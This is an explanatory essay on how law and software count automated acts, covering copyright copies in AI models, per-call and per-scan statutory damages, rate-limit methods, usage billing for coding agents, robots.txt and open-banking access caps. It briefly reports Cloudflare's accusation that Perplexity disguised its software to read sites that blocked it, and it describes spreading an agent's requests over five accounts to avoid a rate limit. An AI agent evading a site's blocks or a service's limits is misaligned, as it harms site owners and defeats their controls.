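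The finished recordings did last long enough to be copies. If 1,000 customers recorded the same film, the system stored 1,000 copies. But the court held that each customer made their own copy by pressing the button, much as someone who uses a shop's photocopier makes the photocopy. It distinguished giving a command to a machine that carries it out automatically from asking an employee who then operates the machine. An AI agent that chooses which files to save doesn't fit either description well.

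Article 5(1) of the EU's 2001 copyright directive exempts a temporary copy if it is transient or incidental, is an essential part of a technological process, and has no independent economic significance. The copy's only purpose must also be to transmit the work through a network or allow a lawful use.

In *Infopaq International A/S v Danske Dagblades Forening* (2009), the European Court of Justice considered whether this exception covered a Danish clippings service. According to Out-Law, Infopaq scanned newspapers, converted the images to text and searched for its clients' keywords. It kept each keyword with the five words on either side and deleted the rest. One article could therefore produce a scanned image, a text file, an 11-word extract and a printout of the extract.

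The Court considered these steps separately. A copy is transient only if it lasts no longer than the process needs (a test discussed in SCL's *Ghosts in the Machine*) and the process deletes it automatically. The printout failed this test because paper lasts until a person throws it out. The Court added that copying even 11 words can count as reproduction if they express the author's own creativity. In a later case, it held that the screen and cache copies a person makes by viewing a website are exempt (SCL's *CJEU Judgment*). An agent that saves the pages it reads in long-term memory would have more trouble qualifying for the exemption, since nothing deletes those copies automatically.

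### One award for each work

These exceptions still leave many copies that count, but section 504(c) of the US Copyright Act keeps statutory damages from growing with the number of copies. A copyright owner who chooses statutory damages instead of proving a loss receives one award for each work infringed. The award is normally between $750 and $30,000, and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.

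Record companies used this section against Jammie Thomas-Rasset, who had shared music online. They sued over 24 songs, and in 2012 an appeals court approved $9,250 for each, or $222,000. The companies didn't have to prove how many people had downloaded the songs, which would have been very difficult. Prosecutors in the *Piersall* case lost 14 of their 15 convictions because they couldn't prove that kind of number.

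Counting works rather than copies has a weakness. Someone who copies 1,000 songs once each owes at least $750,000, while someone who copies one song a million times might owe $750. Courts can partly correct for this by choosing a higher figure within the range, and the owner can claim actual losses and the infringer's profits instead.

### Is a trained AI model a copy?

Two courts considered this question in November 2025, a week apart. In Munich, GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics. The Regional Court found that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics in a form users could extract, and held that this memorisation was a reproduction, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*. It ordered OpenAI not to reproduce the lyrics or store them on infrastructure in Germany. A model made a further reproduction when it repeated a lyric in answer to a simple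 prompt (Osborne Clarke's *GEMA vs. OpenAI*, 2025).

Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that it took place in the UK (Tobitt, 2025). It still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an intangible thing such as software could be an infringing copy (Mondaq, *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims*). But she rejected the claim because the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, "have never contained or stored an infringing copy" (quoted in Sookman, 2025, *Copyright infringement and AI*).

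The rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Munich court had evidence that the lyrics appeared in the output, whereas Smith found that the model before her didn't store Getty's pictures. An English court might decide differently about a model that did. Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, objects that the Munich court stretched "reproduction" too far by applying it to incidental memorisation and to temporary copies made during training. That objection seems fair for the temporary copies but is weaker for the lyrics, because a file that supplies a song's words on request serves much the same purpose as a copy of them.

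Neither ruling is final. OpenAI's case is pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the first court mentioned a Hungarian case, C-250/25, in which the EU's Court of Justice would clarify some of the same questions. Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025 (The IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*). As of early December 2026, there seem to be no reports of a judgment in either appeal.

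Suppose a company runs a model on 1,000 machines, and the model has memorised nine lyrics. On the Munich court's reasoning, there are 9,000 copies before anyone types a prompt, and every answer that repeats a lyric adds another. An American court that awarded statutory damages would still make at most nine awards, one for each lyric.

### $500 for every call

The US Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 has no similar limit. It forbids calls with a recorded voice unless the recipient has agreed to them, and it entitles the recipient to $500 for each violation, or their actual loss if that is greater.

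The Ninth Circuit's *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022) concerned a company that sold weight-loss products through a network of promoters. Lori Wakefield joined in 2012 and left within months. In April 2015 ViSalus called her with recorded messages to try to win back former members. Employees had made such calls at first, but the company had switched to a system that could make tens of thousands "with the push of a button".

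A jury found that ViSalus made four unlawful calls to Wakefield and 1,850,436 to other people, according to the District of Oregon's opinion in *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2020). At $500 per call, the damages for all 1,850,440 calls were $925,220,000. Almost two months after the verdict, the federal regulator excused ViSalus from the written-consent rule for those calls. But ViSalus had already told the court it wasn't relying on consent, so the waiver came too late.

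In *Golan*, a marketing company made 3,242,493 calls in six days to promote the film *Last Ounce of Courage*, using a recording by the politician Mike Huckabee. At $500 a call, damages would have been $1,621,246,500. The company asked to pay ten cents a call. The judge set the figure at $10 a call, or $32,424,930, in *Golan et al v. Veritas Entertainment, LLC et al* (Eastern District of Missouri, 2017), and the Eighth Circuit upheld the reduction in *Golan v. FreeEats.com, Inc* (2019).

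The Eighth Circuit called $1.6 billion "shockingly large" for what the company had done. The company plausibly believed its calls were legal, since the recipients had agreed to calls about religious liberty, a main theme of the film. Only about 7% of the calls reached the question about the film.

### When does a total become unconstitutional?

The Act did not allow the *Golan* judge to award less than $500 a call, so he relied on the Constitution. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take property without due process of law. In *St. Louis, I.M. & S. Railway v. Williams* (1919), the Supreme Court said a statutory penalty violates due process if it is "wholly disproportioned to the offense and obviously unreasonable". The railway had overcharged passengers by 66 cents each and had to pay each of them $75. The Court allowed the penalty, partly because a railway has "numberless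 opportunities" to overcharge.

The difficult question is whether a court should apply this test to each violation or to the total. The Congressional Research Service notes that some appeals courts have looked only at the penalty for each violation. The simple argument for this approach is that if $500 is a fair penalty for one unlawful call, $925 million is a fair penalty for 1.85 million of them.

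The best answer to this argument is based on how legislators choose such sums. An unwanted call does very little measurable harm, and hardly anyone would go to court over a dollar or two, so a payment of $500 gives people a reason to sue. A class action, in which one person sues on behalf of everyone affected, does the same by combining many small claims into a large one. The Ninth Circuit adopted this point from an earlier case. When both are used, the defendant pays for the extra incentive 1.85 million times, although only one lawsuit was needed.

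The Ninth Circuit therefore held that a total can be unconstitutional even when the sum per call is not. It told the trial court to consider factors including the size of the award, how persistent and blameworthy the conduct was, and whether the violations were merely technical. But it expected totals to be unconstitutional "only very rarely". Legislators can also cap totals by statute. The federal debt collection law limits a class's statutory damages to $500,000 or 1% of the collector's net worth, whichever is less, but Congress put no cap in the telephone law.

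Klotz (2024) explains in *Questions Persist After Ruling Skirts $925M TCPA Award Issue* that the trial court in *ViSalus* never settled whether $925 million was too much, because a later ruling avoided the issue. In *Golan*, the judge listed the things his $10 figure was meant to reflect but didn't show how he got from them to $10. He also discussed a Texas court that awarded 21 cents for each junk fax, and a Maryland court that ordered $1 million for 112,000 election-day calls, or about $9 each. A company planning a campaign could hardly have predicted any of these rates. Lennon's lawyer complained of similar uncertainty about when a large number of emails becomes a crime.

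### One violation for every fingerprint scan

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to get consent before they collect fingerprints and other biometric data. It provides damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Latrina Cothron, a manager at the hamburger chain White Castle, had to scan a finger to see her pay stubs and use her work computer. She sued, saying the company had never properly obtained her consent. White Castle argued that it could have broken the law only at the first scan after the Act took effect in 2008, which would have made her claim too late.

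In February 2023, the Illinois Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that every scan and every transmission to another company creates a separate claim (Illinois State Bar Association's *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc*). White Castle estimated that damages could exceed $17 billion if Cothron sued on behalf of as many as 9,500 current and former employees, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) Update*. That is about $1.8 million per employee, or about 1,800 violations each at the lower rate of $1,000. An employee who scans several times a shift would reach that number within a few years.

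The dissenting judges argued that people lose control of their fingerprints only once, when a company first collects them, and that the company gains nothing new from later scans. This is a good argument about the harm, but the majority relied on the wording of the Act, which forbids collecting or disclosing the data without consent and makes no exception for data the company already has.

The majority softened its decision by saying that trial courts have discretion over the amount of damages (Inside Class Actions' *New BIPA claims accrue with every scan or transmission of biometric information*, 2023) and by inviting the legislature to make its intention clear. The legislature did so with an amendment that took effect on 2 August 2024. A company that repeatedly collects the same biometric data from the same person by the same method now commits "a single violation", and the person can recover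 damages at most once (DLA Piper's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA's 2024 Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively*, 2026). If a company collects 9,500 people's fingerprints, that comes to at most $9.5 million at the lower rate and $47.5 million at the higher one.

The amendment didn't mention pending lawsuits. Three federal trial courts held that it covered only new cases (Paul Hastings' *7th Circuit Confirms BIPA Amendment Has Retroactive Application*), and an Illinois state court had taken the same view (Duane Morris' *Illinois Federal Court Certifies Interlocutory Appeal To Seventh Circuit*). On 1 April 2026, in *Clay v. Union Pacific*, the Seventh Circuit reversed the federal rulings. It reasoned that the amendment changed only the damages, not companies' duties (Illinois State Bar Association's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company*). On this view, White Castle's employees may have suffered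 as many wrongs as before, but they can't recover separate damages for each one.

In *Clay*, a federal court predicted how the Illinois Supreme Court would rule (Hutchinson, in *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive*), so state courts could still disagree. Experts expect the decision to lower settlements, according to Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026).

### Comparing the repairs

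Legislators and judges have mainly tried to fix this problem in three ways: exempting trivial acts, changing the unit, and limiting the total. These have very different effects on the firm whose agent wrote to 400 suppliers. Suppose the message contained an advertisement, and a law charged $500 for each unwanted advertisement. The agent made 420 attempts to deliver the 400 messages. Suppose it also got the new postcode wrong and sent everyone a correction the next day. The correction contained the same advertisement, and every copy was delivered on the first attempt.

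| Rule | Owed after the first mailing | Owed after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| $500 for each attempt | $210,000 | $410,000 |
| $500 for each attempt, with failed attempts exempt | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| $500 for each person reached | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| $500 for each mailing | $500 | $1,000 |
| $500 for each attempt, up to $50,000 in total | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| $10 for each attempt | $4,200 | $8,200 |

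Exempting the failed attempts is easy to justify, since nobody received them, but it saves the firm only $10,000. Exemptions work well in copyright because most copies a computer makes are trivial, whereas nearly all of the agent's messages reached someone.

Counting people works better for fingerprints than for messages, because a company that already has someone's fingerprint learns little from another scan, while each further unwanted message is another nuisance. Suppose the agent got stuck and sent the advertisement to each supplier 1,000 times. If the law counted people, the firm would still owe $200,000, which leaves out nearly all of the nuisance. If it counted messages, the firm would owe $200 million, which would bankrupt most firms. Counting mailings is worse still, because the firm would owe the same $500 for 400 recipients as for four million.

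A cap prevents ruin, but the firm in the example reaches it after 100 attempts and pays nothing for the other 320. The cap also brings back the problem of counting, because a court has to decide whether the correction falls under the first mailing's cap or has its own.

The main argument for leaving per-act penalties alone is deterrence. A company that can send another million messages for almost nothing needs a reason not to, and a penalty that grows with volume provides one. Companies also escape punishment for most of their unlawful calls, so the penalty for the calls that reach a court has to make up for the rest. The Supreme Court's remark about "numberless opportunities" in *Williams* fits robocalls even better than railway fares.

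The argument supports a penalty that keeps growing with each call, but it doesn't show that the rate has to be $500. If a recorded call earns the caller ten cents on average, and there is a one in 50 chance of having to pay for it, a penalty of $5 a call is enough to remove the profit. A $500 penalty would be needed only if the chance were one in 5,000. A lower rate that applies to every call therefore seems better than a high rate with a cap, if legislators set it in advance. When judges lower the rate only because the total is enormous, as in *Golan*, the largest campaigns pay the least per call.

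Volume matters for accidents too. The firm chose how carefully to set up its agent, even though it didn't intend to send 400,000 messages when the agent got stuck. A penalty for each message gives it a reason to install an automatic stop. That reason gets no stronger once the total penalty exceeds everything the firm owns, so a $200 million bill deters a firm worth $2 million no more than a $2 million bill would.

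Copyright law would treat the mailing differently. Suppose the agent had illustrated the message with a photograph of the firm's new street, copied from a website without permission. The relay servers' momentary copies probably wouldn't count, and the 400 delivered copies would all be of one work, so the minimum award in the US would be $750. But if the agent had used a different photograph in each message, the copies would be of 400 works, and the minimum would be $300,000.

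## How do rate limits work, and what do they miss?

A fine for each message gives a firm a reason to stop a runaway agent, but the fine comes long after the messages. A rate limit takes effect while the agent is running. It is an act-counting rule that a server enforces automatically by refusing or delaying requests from any program that has made too many in a given time. Rate limits keep one program from overloading a service and leave capacity for others. *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, Martinez and Miller, 2026), a draft internet standard, says some services also use them to make money.

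### Three ways to count requests over time

The simplest method is a fixed window. If the limit is 300 requests a minute, the server keeps a counter for each user, adds one for every request, and refuses further requests once the counter reaches 300. It resets the counter to zero at the start of each minute. A user can therefore send 600 requests in two seconds without breaking the limit, by sending 300 in the last second of one minute and 300 in the first second of the next.

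A sliding window avoids this by counting the requests made in the previous 60 seconds. The server records the time of each request. When a new one arrives, it discards the records that are more than 60 seconds old and refuses the request if 300 remain. This takes more memory, since the server stores up to 300 timestamps for each user instead of one number. Some servers estimate the count instead. A quarter of the way through a minute, for example, they add 75% of the previous minute's total to the current minute's total.

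The third method is the token bucket. For example, a bucket might start full and hold at most 100 tokens. Each request uses one token, and the server adds five tokens a second until the bucket is full again. When the bucket is empty, requests have to wait or fail. Someone who has been inactive for a while can send 100 requests at once, but nobody can keep up more than five a second for long. (These tokens are counters, unrelated to the fragments of text that AI companies call tokens.) Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes a token bucket for customers whose software uses the company's models. It warns that a limit of 60 requests a minute may work as a limit of one a second, so a short burst can fail even if the customer sends far fewer than 60 that minute.

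Suppose the firm with 400 suppliers keeps its contacts and its email with one service, and its agent sends all 430 requests at once. The first 100 empty the bucket. The other 330 go through at five a second, which takes 66 seconds. If the agent splits the requests evenly among five accounts, each with its own bucket, each account makes 86 requests and none has to wait.

All the methods in this table allow an average of 300 requests a minute for each account:

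| Method | Most requests in any two seconds | Wait for the last of 430 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed window of one minute | 600 | Up to 60 seconds |
| Sliding window of 60 seconds | 300 | 60 seconds |
| Token bucket (100 tokens, five a second) | 110 | 66 seconds |
| Five accounts, each with such a bucket | 550 | None |

Longer windows allow larger bursts. A limit of 10,000 requests in 1,000 seconds averages ten a second, but a program could use it all in the first few seconds. Polli and colleagues therefore recommend adding a limit with a shorter window. In one of their examples, a user may send ten requests a second, 60 a minute and 1,000 an hour. They also warn against resetting everyone's daily limit at the same moment, because all the waiting programs are likely to return together. A server can prevent this by varying the waiting times it announces.

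### What the limit counts and whom it charges

Anyone who sets a rate limit has to choose a unit of count and decide whose allowance each request uses up. The draft standard would let a server attach its limits to its replies in a standard form, so that a program could slow down before the server refused its requests. The server can specify the unit of count with a "quota unit" and identify the allowance with a "partition key".

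The draft defines three quota units: requests, bytes of content, and requests in progress at the same time. Even requests can be hard to count, because each server determines whether a particular request uses up any quota, and the draft doesn't specify whether failed requests count. The firm's 20 failed messages might use up 20 requests of its quota or none. A relay between the two computers may also repeat a request without notifying the program that sent it, which would make the program's own count too low.

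A server can give a separate allowance to each user, each application, each type of request or some combination of these. The agent with five accounts avoided the delay only because the service limited each account separately. If the service had limited the firm as a whole, all five accounts would have shared one bucket and the last request would have waited 66 seconds. Anthropic prevents this by setting its limits for a whole organisation.

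Visitors to a public website usually don't have accounts, so the site can't count requests by account. It can count requests from each internet address instead, but the digital rights group EFF points out that this gets difficult when someone spreads crawlers, programs that collect web pages automatically, over many addresses. Counting by address can also be too strict. If a whole university shares one address, a limit meant for one reader would lock out hundreds of students.

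The draft standard includes an error message that a server can send when the pattern of requests, not just their number, suggests malice or a mistake. The draft leaves it to the server to decide what such a pattern looks like.

### When one request does the work of thousands

The number of requests is a good measure of the load on a server only if each request takes about the same amount of work to answer. Many services now let a program ask for a lot of data in one request, often in a query language called GraphQL. GitHub's *Resource limitations* explains that a single GraphQL query could replace thousands of ordinary requests. That query would fall far below a limit on the number of requests, but answering it could take as much work as answering the thousands it replaced.

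GitHub therefore charges points. In the example in GitHub's *Rate limits and query limits for the GraphQL API*, a program asks for 100 code repositories, 50 issues from each, and 60 labels from each issue. GitHub calculates the price as follows:

1. Finding the repositories takes one request.
2. Finding the issues takes one request for each repository, or 100.
3. Finding the labels takes one request for each issue, or 5,000.
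4. The total is 5,101, which GitHub divides by 100 and rounds to get 51 points.

The reply to this one query could contain 300,000 labels.

A rate limit can count what a query requests or what it actually uses. Buildkite's *GraphQL resource limits*, from a company that helps programmers test and release software, describes a query for up to 500 of an organisation's "pipelines". If the organisation has only ten, the actual complexity is about 13 points, far less than the requested complexity. Buildkite refuses any query whose requested complexity is above 50,000. This lets the server refuse a query before doing any work, but it sometimes turns away one that would have needed little. Shopify, whose software runs online shops, deducts an estimate from the client's allowance first and returns the difference once it knows what the query used.

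AI companies have the same difficulty, since a request may contain anything from a short question to an entire book. Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API* lists three limits that apply together: requests per minute, tokens the model reads per minute, and tokens it writes per minute. A customer who exceeds any of them gets an error message and a wait time.

These systems are much better than a plain count at protecting servers, but they don't measure harm to anyone else. An agent can delete a firm's entire customer database with one command, which may take the server less than a second. A million requests to look up single records would keep the server far busier and leave the database intact. Under a limit on requests, the deletion would count for one-millionth as much as the lookups, and under a limit on computing resources it might not count for much more. A firm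 worried about deletions needs a limit on the number of records an agent may delete, or a separate permission for deleting anything.

### Why coding tools stopped counting requests

GitHub's abandoned premium request was part of a wider change. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, used to allow 500 requests a month under what its *Plans & Usage* called "a simple request-based system", though some models used up two requests at a time. On 16 June 2025 the company switched its $20 plan to limits on computing. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *Cursor*, it explained that the hardest requests now cost ten times as much as simple ones.

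Cursor also said in *Clarifying June 16 Pro Changes* that it had removed all limits on the number of tool calls in one request. A customer asked whether this ended an internal limit of 200. Without a limit, a request could contain almost any amount of work, so selling requests at a fixed price made little sense.

The plan now included $20 of use of the most advanced models, at their makers' API prices. Cursor apologised for explaining the change poorly and offered refunds to people who had received unexpected charges between 16 June and 4 July.

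GitHub initially charged a flat price for each coding session, which it said would let customers delegate up to 20 times as many tasks. Its billing unit, the premium request, became harder to interpret as the company added exceptions. Since June 2026, GitHub has charged customers still on the old annual plans 13 premium requests for each code review. Nobody makes 13 requests during a review, so the number is a price rather than a count.

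Under the current terms in GitHub's *Usage-based billing for individuals*, customers spend credits worth one cent each, at a rate that depends on the model and the number of tokens. The $10 plan includes 1,500 credits a month. A third of these are a "flex allotment", which GitHub can change. GitHub (2026) added this allotment before the new system began, after customers asked whether their allowance would last through longer agent runs.

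In July 2025, Anthropic responded to subscribers who left its coding agent running day and night by announcing weekly limits, which it expected to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. One person on a $200 plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing, according to the statement quoted by Willison (2025). The company described the limits in hours. VentureBeat's *Anthropic throttles Claude rate limits, devs call foul* reports that most subscribers to the largest plan could expect 240 to 480 hours a week with one model, Sonnet 4. A week has 168 hours, so a subscriber could reach those figures only by running more than one copy of the agent at once. The time it takes to use up an hour of the limit therefore depends on how many copies are running, much as the amount of work in a request varies.

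Most of Anthropic's paid plans have one limit that resets every five hours and another that resets weekly. Customers who reach a limit can pay for further use at standard API rates, according to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*. Anthropic had planned to change the terms for people who run Claude from their own programs, but *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* says the company put those changes on hold in June 2026. For now, a program signed in with a subscription counts against the same limits as messages the subscriber types.

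Tokens are also an uneven unit, because their price depends on the model. Cursor's *Models & Pricing* lists $50 per million tokens written by Claude Fable 5.1 and 50 cents per million written by Claude Haiku 5.5, if the request is short. A cap of a million tokens could therefore allow a hundred times as much spending with Fable as with Haiku. Cursor's newer plans avoid this by giving each customer a weekly pool of usage, which different models use up at different rates. The pool excludes other companies' models, which customers pay for at list price.

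### What websites ask of automated visitors

Companies that sell coding tools can bill their customers, but most websites have no contract with the programs that visit them. Since the 1990s, many websites have published a file called robots.txt, which lists pages that crawlers should avoid. The standard RFC 9309 has defined the file's format since 2022. Each rule allows or disallows parts of the site and can apply to a named crawler or to all crawlers.

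The robots.txt standard has no rule about frequency. A site's owner can use it to ask a crawler to stay out of an archive, but not to ask it to load at most one page every ten seconds. Some owners add a "crawl-delay" line for this purpose, but it isn't part of the standard, and Google's crawler ignores it. Under the standard, robots.txt also doesn't grant or withhold authorisation, so the file works only if the crawler's owner cooperates.

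Companies disagree about whether robots.txt applies when an AI assistant opens a page to answer a user's question. The standard is written for "crawlers", which it describes as automatic clients. Google has said that its tools generally ignore robots.txt when a user requests the page. In August 2025 Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, accused Perplexity of disguising its software as an ordinary browser to read sites that had blocked it. Perplexity answered that fetching a page for a user differs from crawling because the assistant reads only what it needs to answer that person's question.

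Perplexity's distinction is reasonable for one person and one page, since the site would have served the same page if the person had opened it. It is weaker when a question leads an assistant to open 50 pages, most of which the person would never have looked at. A rule about frequency would handle both cases better than an argument about the word "crawler". But sites also object for reasons unrelated to load, such as losing readers who would have seen their advertisements, and a lower frequency would only partly satisfy the sites.

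Bots can put a considerable load on a website. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found that bots made about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the traffic that was most expensive to serve, according to a post reproduced in The Signpost (2025), a newspaper written by Wikipedia editors. Per page view, bots therefore generated more than three times as much of this expensive traffic as people did. The foundation's *Bot traffic at Wikimedia*, a set of slides for a group of internet researchers, reports that the foundation was using 50% more bandwidth than in January 2024, mostly because of bots.

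Bots cost Wikimedia more to serve than people do because they read different pages. Many people look up the same few topics, so Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages in data centres near its readers. Engadget's *Wikipedia is struggling with voracious AI bot crawlers* explains that bots read pages in bulk, including obscure ones that only the core data centres can supply. A limit on page views would count a popular article the same as an obscure one. Wikimedia could limit how many requests from each visitor reach the core data centres, but visitors couldn't know in advance which pages would count towards that limit.

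These figures are from early 2025, and they probably miss some agents. Browsers usually run JavaScript, the code that makes web pages interactive, and Wikimedia noticed the bots because most of the resource-heavy traffic didn't run it. An agent that works through a real browser does run JavaScript, so this test would classify the agent as a person.

Several groups want to give site owners a more detailed way to say what agents may do. Samuele Marro and colleagues have proposed a file called agent-permissions.json, which lists the actions agents may take on a site's pages, such as clicking a button, and can direct them to a route better suited to software. This would improve on robots.txt, which can't distinguish reading a page from filling in a form, but compliance would still be voluntary.

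### The case for counting requests anyway

Despite these weaknesses, many services still count requests, partly because counting takes little computation. A server needs only a counter and a clock, and can refuse a request without examining it closely or inferring the sender's intent. Two servers that apply the same limit to the same requests will reach the same result. A limit based on a request's likely harm would require judging that harm thousands of times a second.

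Simple counts are also predictable. In a forum post called *As an old user, I want more clarity from the new pricing*, a Cursor customer recalls that with 500 requests a month, everyone knew each one used 0.2% of their allowance. The customer accepts that agents have made requests unequal, but dislikes paying by the token because the agent might spend far too long on trivial details. This is a good objection, because a company that charges a fixed price per request loses money when its agent wastes effort, and so has a reason to make the agent efficient. Customers who pay by the token pay for that waste themselves, although the company is much better able to reduce it.

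A simple count is also easier for people to check. When Amazon introduced pricing for its coding tool Kiro, many customers noticed that their requests were running out surprisingly fast. The company found a bug that had charged several requests for some tasks (Ijaz, *Important Kiro pricing updates*). An overcharge in tokens would have been harder to notice, since few people know how many tokens a task should take.

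A service can limit use in more than one unit. GitHub limits complex queries by points but also allows no more than 100 requests at the same time, and Anthropic limits both requests and tokens. The simple count of requests then protects against mistakes in the more complicated count.

A rate limit also slows software down, which gives people some time to step in. Suppose the firm's agent gets stuck and tries to send 400,000 messages through a single bucket. At five a second this would take about 22 hours, so an employee would have a good chance of stopping it before most of the messages went out. The same limit is little help if the agent sends each supplier one message with the wrong postcode, because the whole mailing takes only 66 seconds. Slowing the service to one message a minute would leave time to catch the error, but every mailing of that size would then take most of a working day.

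## What happened when regulators capped the requests of banking and trading software?

Companies usually choose their own rate limits, but regulators and stock exchanges have restricted or charged for software's requests in banking and share trading. The EU limits how often a budgeting app may read a bank account when the customer isn't asking for the data, but it is close to abolishing this limit. In 2012, a Canadian regulator and the stock exchanges in Milan and Oslo began charging for some or all of the messages that trading software sends. Economists then studied the effects on the markets.

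### Four times a day

The EU's second Payment Services Directive gives people the right to let other companies, called account information services, read their payment accounts. A typical one is a budgeting app that shows someone's accounts at several banks in one place. The app usually gets the data through an application programming interface (API), a channel the bank provides for other companies' software, and each request is called an API call.

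Article 36 of a 2018 EU regulation lets the app read an account whenever the customer is actively requesting the information. At other times, the app may do so "no more than four times in a 24-hour period", unless the bank agrees to more and the customer consents.

A bank asked whether this meant four sessions or four API calls, since an app might need one call for the balance and another for the transactions. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that answers questions about these rules, said the app may make four requests, which are not the same as sessions or API calls. Each request may cover every type of information the app is allowed to see, once each. A request may take one API call or several, depending on how the bank designed its API.

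Suppose a bank's API supplies the balance in one call and the recent transactions in three. The choice of unit then makes a large difference:

| Unit of count | API calls allowed in 24 hours | Complete updates in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| API call | 4 | 1 |
| Request, as the EBA defines it | 16 | 4 |
| Session, with no limit on calls within it | Unlimited | Unlimited |

If the EBA had counted API calls, a bank could have made a rival's app less useful by spreading the same data over more calls. If it had counted sessions, an app could have kept one session open all day and fetched the balance every minute. The EBA's unit prevents both because it depends on what information the app receives, not on how many calls or sessions are used to deliver it. However, it doesn't measure the amount of information, so a request for one day of transactions counts the same as a request for a year of them.

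### When is a customer asking?

The cap applies only when the customer is not actively requesting the data, so the EBA also had to explain what an active request is. The bank that raised the question was worried about the cost of extra capacity if opening an app was enough. The EBA answered that the customer must be in a session and do something to request the information, such as pressing a button that the app's maker has provided for this purpose. A standing instruction to fetch data whenever possible does not count as an active request, nor does a setting that refreshes the data automatically each time the customer opens the app.

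A customer who presses "refresh" ten times in a day therefore uses none of the four requests, while one whose app refreshes on opening uses all four by the fourth visit, even though both are looking at the same screen and want the same figures. A bank also can't easily tell the two cases apart, because the API calls can request identical data and only the app can detect whether anyone pressed a button.

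The same difficulty would arise with an AI agent. If a customer tells an agent to check every hour whether they are overdrawn, that is a standing instruction, and the agent would run out of requests after the fourth check. If they ask for their current balance, they are actively requesting it. But suppose they ask the agent to plan the month's bills, then leave while it reads the balance six times. The customer took one action, and it isn't clear from the EBA's answer whether that action covers all six readings.

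### Why the cap made alerts late

In 2019, a participant in an EBA working group argued that the cap prevented apps from sending timely alerts. An app that spaces its four daily requests evenly checks every six hours, so it could miss a suspicious withdrawal for almost six hours. The participant feared that such delays would lead customers to go back to their own bank's app. The participant also thought the cap was meant to stop other companies' software from overloading the websites that customers use, so it had no purpose where a bank had built a separate channel for that software.

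The EBA (2019) replied that the cap applies to both kinds of channel. A bank and an app could agree on more frequent access, or the bank could notify the app whenever something changed, but no bank had to do either. The participant had already said that making such agreements with every bank was impractical.

Notifications would have suited almost everyone better. If an account had three transactions in a day, the bank would send three messages, each within moments of the transaction, and the app would not need to keep checking. The cap reduced the load on banks but gave them no reason to offer notifications, and a bank that competes with budgeting apps has some reason not to.

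### The new regulation drops the number

The EU is replacing these rules with a Payment Services Regulation. The European Commission's first draft, which Better Regulation's *Obligations of account servicing payment service providers regarding account information services* (2023) reproduces, left out the cap. So did the compromise text that the Council of the EU circulated in April 2026. Under Article 41 of that text, banks must let an app read an account whether or not the customer is actively requesting the information. The app must make the customer aware of this beforehand, but one notice in the contract is enough.

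The text relies on other protections. An app may use the data only for the service the customer permitted, a limit much like the GDPR's rule on purposes. Each bank must also provide a dashboard that lists the customer's consents, the purpose of each, the types of data involved and the dates of access. The customer can withdraw a consent there at any time.

This exchange is sensible for most customers, who care more about who reads their accounts and why than about whether it happens four or five times a day. But the dashboard is only required to show dates, so an app that reads an account 500 times in a day could look the same as one that reads it once. Banks will also have to bear the cost of frequent reading. They can't charge for basic access, and they can refuse it only for reasons connected with unauthorised or fraudulent access, which don't include heavy use.

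The regulation isn't law yet. The Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0, but the European Parliament still has to vote (Berryman 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). The regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force (HSF Kramer, *The new EU payments rulebook*), so the four-times rule will probably apply to apps until late 2028 at the earliest.

### American banks and the 13% figure

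The United States never adopted a fixed number of requests. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open banking regulation in 2026* (2026) explains that Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act gives consumers a right to electronic information about their financial products. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule to implement that right. A federal court's *Order Granting Injunction* (2025) describes how, under the rule, industry bodies that the Bureau recognises can write standards for banks, which may define reasonable limits on how often other companies access the data. This is more flexible than a fixed number, but "reasonable" remains undefined until someone writes the standard.

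The court's order stopped the Bureau from enforcing the rule while the Bureau reconsiders it. Without the order, the first banks would have had to comply by 1 April 2026 (Cozen O’Connor's *Section 1033 Compliance Date* (2026)). The Bureau had planned to replace the rule quickly but returned to the slower process of public consultation, according to Bloomberg's *CFPB Returns to Full Open-Banking Rewrite After Cash Infusion* (2026). On 30 March an appeals court paused the lawsuits over the old version because the Bureau had already conceded that this version was unlawful (Orrick's *Sixth Circuit pauses appeals challenging CFPB’s open banking rule pending rulemaking* (2026)).

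JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, has responded to frequent requests by charging for them. It received 1.89 billion requests for data from other companies' software in June 2025, according to Advisor Perspectives' *In JPMorgan’s Data Deal With Plaid, the Giants Cement Their Position* (2025). Customers initiated 13% of these, or about 246 million, and software acting on its own made the other 1.64 billion. Most of the requests came through aggregators such as Plaid, which connect many apps to many banks. People open their banking apps about twice every three days, according to Bank of America data cited in *In JPMorgan’s Deal With Plaid, the Giants Win* (Rubinstein, 2025).

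Customers may have wanted many of the other 87% of requests. Someone who signs up for low-balance alerts, for example, wants the automatic requests that those alerts depend on. JPMorgan also had a motive to publicise the 13% figure, because it was negotiating fees with the aggregators at the time. The bank's more specific complaint is harder to dismiss. Its representative said that some aggregators collected as much as 50% more customer information than the apps needed, as Payments Dive reports.

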